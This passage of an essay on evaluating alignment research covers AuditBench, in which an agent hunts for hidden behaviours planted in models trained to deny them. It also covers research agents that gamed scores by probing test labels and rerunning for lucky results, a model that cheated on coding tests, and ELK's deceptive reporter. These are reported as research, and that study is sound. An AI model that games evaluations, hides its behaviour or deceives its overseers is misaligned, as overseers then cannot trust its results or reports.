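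The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, that makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and, in most games, use one additional tool. At the end of each game it made ten guesses, and it won if another model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. It played 16 games against every target model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

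| What the agent could use | Games won |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three other ways to prompt the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of test model, though they did help in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in one of 16 games with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder. Three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15.

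The agent won 58.0% of its games on average with the best tool, but its win rate varied widely between groups of models. It won 86.6% and 82.6% of its games on the two groups that had learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, it must have won only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training against admission, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its win rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

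The best tool has the target model continue raw text, and it succeeds on models that learned their behaviour from raw text, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. So the score probably depends partly on how well a tool suits the way they made the test models. If they had built only the half of the models that learned from raw text, the tool would have won about 85% of games, and auditing would have looked nearly solved.

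Roger was therefore right that much depends on the test models, but his prediction that tools would almost always succeed or almost always fail was less accurate. It fits the results for the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, which the agent rarely caught with chat alone but caught in 14 or 15 of 16 games with the right tool. It does not fit the autoencoder's result of eight out of 16.

Building the test models also introduced errors. Some models sometimes continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the stronger training against admission, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs were faulty. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In their March announcement, before the correction, the agent's success rate with chat alone had been about 37%. The same family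 of tools ranked first before and after the correction, so the ranking held up fairly well, as it had with ImageNet.

### Tools that work until somebody uses them

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this check but still didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

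Often the agent didn't use the techniques it had. In two-thirds of the games where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did. When this technique was available, the agent won about as often as with chat alone, so a reviewer who looked only at that result would have called the technique useless. But the technique became the best in the benchmark once a second model wrote the inputs and ran them in bulk. The reviewer's verdict would have been a clear false rejection, even though the experiment was careful and the measure sensible.

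Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries of an earlier audit, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those games it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report flaws they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent also missed conclusions that a person might have drawn. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

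So the score measures a tool and its user together. A better agent might have understood the clue about programming contests, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Agents much more capable than Haiku 4.5 are now available, so some of these verdicts may already be out of date. The score can also overrate a tool, as Greenblatt had pointed out. A tool may help an AI agent a lot by making up for a weakness in the agent, while a human expert could get the same result with a bit more effort.

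*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which gave automated auditors material such as a codebase or transcripts of earlier tests, reports that the same auditor's results can vary with the context it receives.

Reporting results with and without an agent side by side would help. If a tool's output contains good evidence but the agent still fails, researchers have a reason to keep working on how the tool presents that evidence. But a company that wants to rely on the tool for a release decision should care much more about whether its own auditors find flaws when they use it.

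### Who has used AuditBench since

Several groups have used parts of AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, comes closest to what Marks had in mind. It tests two ways of comparing a model with a reference version, using all 56 AuditBench models. One of them clearly beat earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations. That weakness could easily have gone unnoticed on a less varied benchmark.

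*Distill to Detect* (2026) borrows the agent and the scoring rule but applies them to its own test models, which have hidden preferences for things like owls or Fanta. The agent has to name the preference to get credit, and noticing that a model "seems biased" is not enough.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) did the reverse and borrowed only the models, which came from a second AuditBench set based on a smaller language model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers first filtered these models by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, using criteria set in advance, and kept seven. Checking test models this way before trusting them is a sensible precaution.

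Kane and colleagues' method briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model picks it up. It distinguished all seven models from the original version. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour, and most of the difficulty in an AuditBench game is in finding the right suspicion. The method would therefore probably score poorly on AuditBench, even if it were excellent at confirming suspicions. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured its error rates or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

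None of this shows whether a tool that does well on planted flaws also finds real ones. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment of that severity. The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved. The lack of warning makes Greenblatt's worry more concrete, though it is not evidence that AuditBench ranks tools in the wrong order. Researchers could also use this case to run the sort of game Marks wanted, by giving agents the pre-release versions of the models and seeing which tools, if any, lead them to the problem.

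### AI agents that do research against a score

Once a computer can score a method, AI agents can develop the method too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, connects this problem to supervising AI that is smarter than people. The score was similar to the share of headroom closed, except that the headroom was the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct labels.

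Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked a total of 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts. Still, the improvement is very large, given that people had been working on the problem for some time.

It is less clear how far this carries over. The agents had worked on judging which of two chat responses is better. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they applied it badly.

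The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers for the test data by changing one prediction and watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model repeatedly and kept the version that happened to score highest. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

Two observations from this project concern how a score affects the choice of ideas. When all nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, much as machine learning researchers did after 2012. They made faster progress and ended with a higher score when each started from a different direction. The second observation, from early development, is more tentative. A search procedure that uses only the final score may drop a whole approach because one training run went wrong, whereas an agent that reads the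 training records can find the fault, fix it and try again. If that is right, researchers can avoid some false rejections by checking why a method scored badly, without changing the measure.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, took more precautions. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the results. If a method closed 60% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

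The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of these attempts became a reported method. They also set a minimum standard for general abilities, but it may have been too lenient, because the samples were so small that a method failed only if it lost roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

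Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Still, there is little doubt that the agents can reduce known failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias.

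There is less evidence that agents can come up with really new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect had recent models, including Claude Fable 5, try to improve a training score without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that succeeded all resembled published ones.

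This doesn't conflict with the agents' success in the alignment experiments, because a method can raise a score without being new. The human baseline also matters. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with people who spent a week tuning existing methods. Agents could well do better than an ordinary week of human research but worse than the best ideas people have in a year.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two questions is a small sample, and the graders may have been strict about a subject they had spent months on. Still, this kind of grading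 works for research that has no benchmark.

If agents can improve almost any score easily, a poor choice of score will do more damage than it did when each improvement took a graduate student a year. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

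Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. That may happen, but funders may also put more money into a project whose score rises within days than into one supported only by an argument.

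## Judging theoretical agendas that have nothing to measure yet

Some alignment researchers have only arguments so far, because they want definitions and theorems before experiments. Funders still have to decide whether to pay for this work. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an idea is worth pursuing, but applying them depends mostly on the evaluator's judgment, so in practice people have relied on expert review and the search for counterexamples.

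### Twelve reviewers and a small grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The nonprofit's main research agenda, Agent Foundations, was to work out in theory how a reliable AI should reason and make decisions, whether or not any computer could do it efficiently.

Much of the agenda concerned logical uncertainty. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit, so one in ten seems sensible. But under ordinary probability theory the answer has to be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π and a perfect reasoner would already know it. MIRI wanted a theory for reasoners that can't finish the calculation.

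MIRI chose five recent results for review. Open Philanthropy recruited eight outside academics, mostly computer science professors, and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The academics judged whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation. One answer the form suggested for difficulty was that a graduate student could make comparable progress in about a month. Only the advisers had to say whether the work would reduce risks from AI.

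Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

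Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the detailed objections. One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, describes a program that takes a mathematical statement and a number n and returns a probability, which settles down as n grows. An outside reviewer pointed out that the running time grows double-exponentially with n, and that someone who has to act on an early estimate can't tell how close it is to the final one. An adviser worried about safety because the program could be certain of something it had not proved and still satisfy the definition, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

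In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's director, Soares (2016), agreed that the paper lacked natural examples. He was less troubled by the doubly exponential running time, which he saw as progress because the theories of ideal reasoning that MIRI had started from cannot be computed at all.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it grow as fast as possible. It still made a grant partly because it distrusted its own assessment of MIRI's work. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and wanted some researchers to think differently from everyone else.

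### How much an unimpressed reviewer shows

Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from the outside reviewers and gave its companion paper 8%. He expected most reviewers to accept the mathematics but doubt that it was hard, or wonder what it was for. He was less accurate about a paper on formal systems that reason about their own proofs. He gave it a 10% chance, but its outside reviewer praised it and guessed that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

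MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of liking the work if there has been real progress and a 5% chance if there hasn't, and that we start with even odds:

P(progress | reviewer unimpressed) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

P(progress | reviewer impressed) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

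The odds change a lot if a reviewer is impressed, but barely if not. The 5% is made up, and MIRI had an obvious interest in lowering expectations, but the calculation helps explain what happened next.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, the funder renewed its support early, with $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding, and he or she praised MIRI's new result on logical induction. In 2016 that result was still unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, though more confident that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

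One person's enthusiasm is enough reason to pursue an idea, but a funder who asks enough people will find an enthusiast, just as a researcher who tries a new interface on enough tasks will find one where it beats the alternatives. So a funder should record how many people it asked, as well as how much the most enthusiastic one liked the work.

The path to logical induction also shows a weakness of reviewing papers one at a time. Soares found neither *Inductive Coherence* nor its companion especially compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The companion paper showed how to learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π one would think a 3 and a 5 equally likely to come up later. The simple methods for these two tasks did not fit together, and attempts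 to combine them led to logical induction. One adviser did notice the conflict in 2016, writing that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper under review.

In 2017 Dewey put the chance that this kind of research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if it matured, at about 10%. He treated the fact that few AI researchers supported it as evidence against it. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, so he doubted that they had simply misunderstood them. But he knew that expert indifference could be misleading, because he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He trusted that work mainly because a few philosophers had studied it seriously and thought well of it, and MIRI's other research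 had less support of this kind.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years, although it saw the pros and cons much as before. The enthusiastic review arguably counted as a stronger case, but the renewal also seems to fit Feyerabend's objection that anyone willing to wait for a research programme to produce results can always wait a little longer.

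MIRI itself ended the arrangement, announcing in a newsletter (MIRI, 2024) that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. The advisers had said something similar about deep learning eight years earlier. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion still called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The work may have changed how people think about AI but come too late to help build it safely. If so, it would be too simple to call the decision to fund it either a success or a false retention.

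### Telling a story in which the idea fails

In his own research, Christiano uses a standard that depends less on who is judging. He proposes a training algorithm and then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm. The story must be consistent with itself and with what we know about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that passes this test.

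*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the method to an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences. It predicts what the camera would show after each of many plans, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief might replace the diamond with a fake. The video would still look fine, although the AI must in some sense know about the swap to predict the video correctly. The problem is how to get the AI to report the swap.

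An obvious proposal is to train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the right answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. To break this proposal, Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. After a clever theft, the translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. The proposal fails because nothing in the training guarantees that we get the translator.

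The next proposal is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then supply the true answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make mistakes in this training. But a reporter could instead imitate an extremely thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would do well in training and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands.

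The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a shorter example. The human simulator reports that the diamond is there whenever the video looks fine, so one might reward reporters for giving more varied answers. A dishonest reporter could then earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video.

One advantage of this method over expert review is that a counterexample's value doesn't depend on who offers it. The method also exposes flaws before anyone has trained a model. But the stories need checking too. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicted what its cameras would show by simulating physics in detail. He then noticed that this was impossible if the simulated world had to include the AI's own computer, but the original flaw came back when he made the story more realistic.

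People can still disagree about which failure stories count. One researcher felt able to object to any algorithm on the grounds that nobody fully controls what a network learns, but Christiano wanted a description of how something bad actually happens. In the vault example, the critic has to argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. These conditions exclude a lot of vague pessimism, but someone still has to judge whether the story is plausible.

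The method can let through an algorithm that fails in a way nobody thought of. It also can't settle practical matters, such as whether an aligned system costs 1% more to train or a hundred times as much. Christiano expects that even a successful theory would need far more applied work than theoretical work afterwards.

Rejecting every proposal that has a conceivable counterexample also rules out ideas that may work. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, at first sight, that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, but they rejected the proposal because it might not. The randomisation test for saliency maps was meant to check a property every good map must have, whereas a training method could work very well in practice even if it failed in some imaginable case. Rejecting such a method does little harm as long as the consequence is mild. After finding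 a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues go back to designing proposals, and they expected even the simplest approaches to play a role in practical work. A funder who cut off every proposal with a known counterexample would cause many more false rejections.

### The pull of easy problems

John Wentworth argued in December 2024 that most of the alignment field had drifted from the problems that matter most to ones where progress is easy to show. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Funders can add to the drift without meaning to. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of its research. The request was fair, but a researcher could make their case easier to evaluate by switching to an easier problem.

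One answer to Wentworth is that theorists also drift toward easier problems, especially when nothing outside the theory corrects them. Soares explained that MIRI worked with logical statements mainly because mathematicians already had good tools for them. That is a sensible way to begin, but it also means choosing what to study by how easy it is to study rather than how much it matters.

In comments that Soares published with his own replies, Yudkowsky wrote that theorists can also drift because people who compete to look impressive tend to choose problems with difficult proofs. He expected the techniques that end up in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with them too. If he is right, Open Philanthropy's question about difficulty would have counted against the best results, though a result can also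 look simple because it is trivial.

Theorists get some feedback from whether their ideas fit together. MIRI's researchers learned a lot when their two methods for logical uncertainty proved incompatible. But this feedback can't show whether the ideas fit the AI systems that people build. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* preferred research that started from real systems. For example, one popular trial-and-error learning algorithm systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Researchers understood the fault, designed a version without it, and found that the new version performed better.

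### Definitions before paradigms

Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, divides their work into three activities: defining what they mean by "AIs" and "well-behaved", exploring what follows from those definitions, and trying to solve the problem as defined. The paper "Logical Induction" does more than one of these, since it defines a criterion for good reasoning and shows that a program can meet it.

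Distinguishing a definition from a solution helps reviewers, because a good definition can be unworkable as a solution. Soares and the reviewer who complained about running time were partly addressing different questions. Soares offered a criterion and evidence that something could satisfy it, while the reviewer wanted to know whether a decision-maker could use the program.

Shimi offered his framing as an alternative to a single paradigm, which he thought would either neglect usefulness or constrain the problem too soon. A commenter replied that the framing was a mild attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and suggested warning more directly that pushing a young and confused field into a paradigm brings in bad assumptions, constrains the problem badly and leaves too little attention for what matters. This warning resembles Ngo's objection to metrics chosen in advance. The commenter also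 thought researchers were already fairly good at avoiding the mistake, and asked what anyone should do differently. Shimi admitted that he had heard the opposing view only in private conversation.

The warning is probably more useful to funders and editors, who can impose a scheme on others. Shimi grants that even his loose scheme has no category for some work, and his main example is Wentworth's research on abstraction. A journal that made every author choose a category would have trouble with that research, but the categories would do no harm as optional labels.

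### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Proving a theorem therefore takes much less effort than it did in 2016, and a published theorem is weaker evidence of talent in the person who publishes it. It is also much less useful to ask how long a graduate student would need to prove it.

AI systems that make proofs easier to find could improve reviews. The outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* guessed that any method with the same property would be about as slow, and strongly suspected that no program could decide how close an early estimate was to the final one. Both are mathematical claims, so a reviewer today could ask an AI system to try to prove or disprove them before writing the report. A researcher with a new definition could likewise ask for its strangest consequences, and drop the definition the same day if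 they were absurd.

But a proof can't show that a definition captures the goal. A better proof wouldn't have answered the adviser who worried that a program could satisfy MIRI's definition and still be dangerously overconfident. This is the construct validity problem again, applied to a definition instead of a test. In Shimi's terms, AI makes it much faster to explore definitions, but people still have to judge which ones are worth exploring. It may also worsen Wentworth's problem if agents produce hundreds of theorems about whichever definition is easiest to work with.

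Researchers who have already turned their goal into a precise problem will probably benefit most from early evaluation standards. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem was hard. More recently, ARC has worked on estimating quantities such as a neural network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC looks for methods that work from the network's weights and do at least as well. For one simple kind of network, it has an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

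This problem has a baseline and a score, so AI agents could work on it much as they did on the tasks Wen and colleagues set them. But the accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, so somebody still has to judge how much such methods would help with a trained network that internally represents the diamond as gone.

AI can also review papers. *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper* describes a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and sufficient evidence, a reviewing agent running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The scientists came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so the result may not carry over to alignment theory. An AI reviewer could probably find errors and missing references there,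 but it would be harder to check whether it can recognise a useful definition, because few settled cases exist to test it on. MIRI's 2016 papers would be poor test cases, since the AI has probably read about logical induction.

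## How strict a standard should be at each stage

The lukewarm reviews of MIRI's work were weak evidence against it, because reviewers would probably have been unimpressed even by real progress. Likewise, how much a failed test counts against a whole agenda depends on how often sound agendas fail at that stage.

A rough calculation needs three numbers. Let p be the chance that an agenda is sound, meaning that it would succeed with enough work. Let q be the chance that a sound agenda passes the test today, and r the chance that an unsound one passes.

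Imagine 1,000 agendas, of which 100 are sound, so p = 0.1. If q = 0.3, 70 of the sound agendas fail. If r = 0.1, 810 of the 900 unsound agendas fail as well. That makes 880 failures, and 70 of them, about 8%, are sound. In general:

chance of being sound after failing = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

chance of being sound after passing = pq / [pq + (1 − p)r]

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured q or r for an alignment agenda. With p = 0.1 throughout, they give:

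| Situation | q | r | Sound after failing | Sound after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young agenda, demanding test | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8% | 25% |
| Mature agenda, same test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 50% |
| Mature agenda, lax test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5% | 11% |

For the young agenda, failing the test lowers the chance that it is sound only from 10% to 8%. Failing the same test a few years later is close to decisive, because a sound agenda should pass by then. Passing the lax test raises the chance by about one percentage point. A saliency map that looked right warranted a similarly small increase in confidence.

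If sound and unsound agendas pass equally often (q = r), the test gives no information. If researchers drift towards easy problems, as John Wentworth fears, unsound agendas may even pass more often than sound ones. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, for example, failing the test raises the probability that an agenda is sound from 10% to 12.5%.

Researchers can estimate r by running the test on something they know to be unsound, such as a network with random weights. They could estimate q by running it on early versions of methods that later worked, including famous successes cited in these debates, such as Sketchpad and Bohr's atom. If those would have failed a strict early test, that is some evidence that q was low, but it doesn't show how many bad ideas would also have failed.

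### When another year is worth its cost

A low chance of success can still justify more work. Let s be the chance that the agenda is sound, V the value of another year's work if it is, and C the cost, including whatever else the researchers could have done. Continuing is worthwhile if

s × V > C

Suppose C is 1 and V is 20, so an agenda needs at least a 5% chance of being sound to be worth another year. The young agenda that failed still has an 8% chance and should continue, while the mature one has a 1% chance and should stop. If V were 100, even the mature one would be worth another year.

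With the 5% threshold, the early test could not have changed the decision to continue, since the young agenda clears the threshold whether it passes or fails the test. The test might still help the researchers find a fault or help a funder decide how much to spend. But if the only question is whether to stop, the funder could have saved the money spent on the test.

The funder can also wait and test again. Suppose the young agenda fails now, and q rises to 0.9 in two years. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, passing the second test raises the chance of soundness from 8% to about 44%, and failing it lowers the chance to about 1%. Getting this second result takes two more years of work.

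The reasoning so far considers one agenda at a time. Using the same test for every agenda adds another risk, which is that a single flaw in the test could reject all of them. Suppose a field has ten sound agendas, each with a 30% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail is under 3%. If a shared flaw makes them pass or fail together, that chance is 70%. An average of three agendas pass in both cases, but the second is much worse for a field that needs at least one of its approaches to work.

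### Keeping a field from agreeing too soon

Everyone in a field can also abandon a good idea without any formal test. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and those of connected colleagues. In models of this kind, they usually choose between two methods and use whichever looks better. If the better method gives poor early results by chance, a well-connected community sees them at once and abandons the method. Nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, a few scientists don't see the poor results and keep using the method.

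Zollman found that in some contexts a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. It was also slower, and this trade-off between reliability and speed was robust.

Lotfi and colleagues cite this result to support their proposals. But according to *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025), later work, including *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that sharing less helps only when the problem is especially hard. Alignment may well be hard in that sense, but it's difficult to know where a real field would fall in such a model.

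The standard historical example also has problems. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. We now know that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of stomach ulcers. Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for detecting it, so he would have got much the same result whether or not the bacteria were there. In the terms used above, q and r were both close to zero. On the usual account, everybody read the study, dropped the bacterial hypothesis and lost about thirty years.

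*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not replicate their findings, and treatments that reduced stomach acid helped patients. Radomski and colleagues therefore think the case does not show harm from too much communication, and suspect better examples will be hard to find.

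It still looks like a harmful false rejection, but it seems to have happened because early versions of a correct idea failed while a rival idea produced useful treatments. Hiding Palmer's paper from half the profession would not have helped much. So the models support having a funder keep a few people on an approach after most have left more than they support alignment researchers keeping results from one another. Even that funding can go on too long. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

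#### Different standards in one field

Michelini and Osorio studied scientists who want different things, which is closer to the situation in alignment than Zollman's model, where all the scientists want the same thing. In their main simulations, 30 scientists look for good combinations of ten design choices. Each scientist changes one choice at a time, keeps the change if it scores better by his or her own standards, and can copy colleagues.

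Communities with moderately different standards did better than communities with a single standard when everyone was in contact with everyone else and shared the approaches they had tried and rejected as well as the ones they had adopted. An approach that one scientist found useless was sometimes what another needed. If scientists shared only their favourites, and only with a couple of neighbours, different standards made them less successful. A moderately diverse community also did worse than a uniform one when scientists split into only two camps on each disputed point.

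In the model, the main measure of success was how well each scientist's final approach met that scientist's own standards, all of which counted as legitimate. A funder of alignment research can't assume every standard is legitimate, because some in the field are probably wrong. The model also leaves out the effort of reading about everybody's rejected approaches. Still, the advice to share them is sensible and takes little effort to follow. A team that drops an interpretability method because it loses to a simple baseline could publish enough detail for someone with a different purpose to pick it up.

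### Paying researchers to risk failure

Researchers know in advance how a funder will react to failure, and they choose their projects accordingly. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this in 2010 and found that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

A small invented example shows why. A researcher has two years and an established method that has a 60% chance of succeeding each year. There is a 45% chance that a new method always succeeds and a 55% chance that it always fails. If the researcher tries the new method in the first year and it fails, they can return to the established method in the second.

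| Choice in the first year | Expected successes if funding is secure | Expected successes if failure in the first year ends the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Established method | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| New method | 1.23 | 0.90 |

The new method is the better choice for a researcher with secure funding, because they can use it again if it works. If one failure ends the grant, the established method is better. Researchers may then submit no ambitious proposals, so the funder never sees one fail.

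In Manso's model, the funder does best by promising in advance not to stop after a poor start, even if stopping would look efficient once the poor results are in. Timely feedback is also important in the model because it helps researchers waste less time on ideas that are not working. Lenient funding therefore works quite well with frequent criticism.

#### Two ways of funding biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looks for this effect in American biomedical research. It begins with Mario Capecchi, who applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared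 a Nobel Prize. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that his story may be atypical, so they compared larger groups.

A typical NIH grant paid for a specific project, with defined deliverables, for about three years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chose people instead of projects. It usually appointed them for five years, gave them detailed criticism from eminent scientists, and let them change direction. Researchers who lost their appointment got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

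HHMI was lenient mainly at the start. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and about 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A researcher's recent publications had no clear effect on the first decision but a significant effect on the second.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH funding. They weighted the second group to resemble the first, then measured how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimates, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. They moved into newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones.

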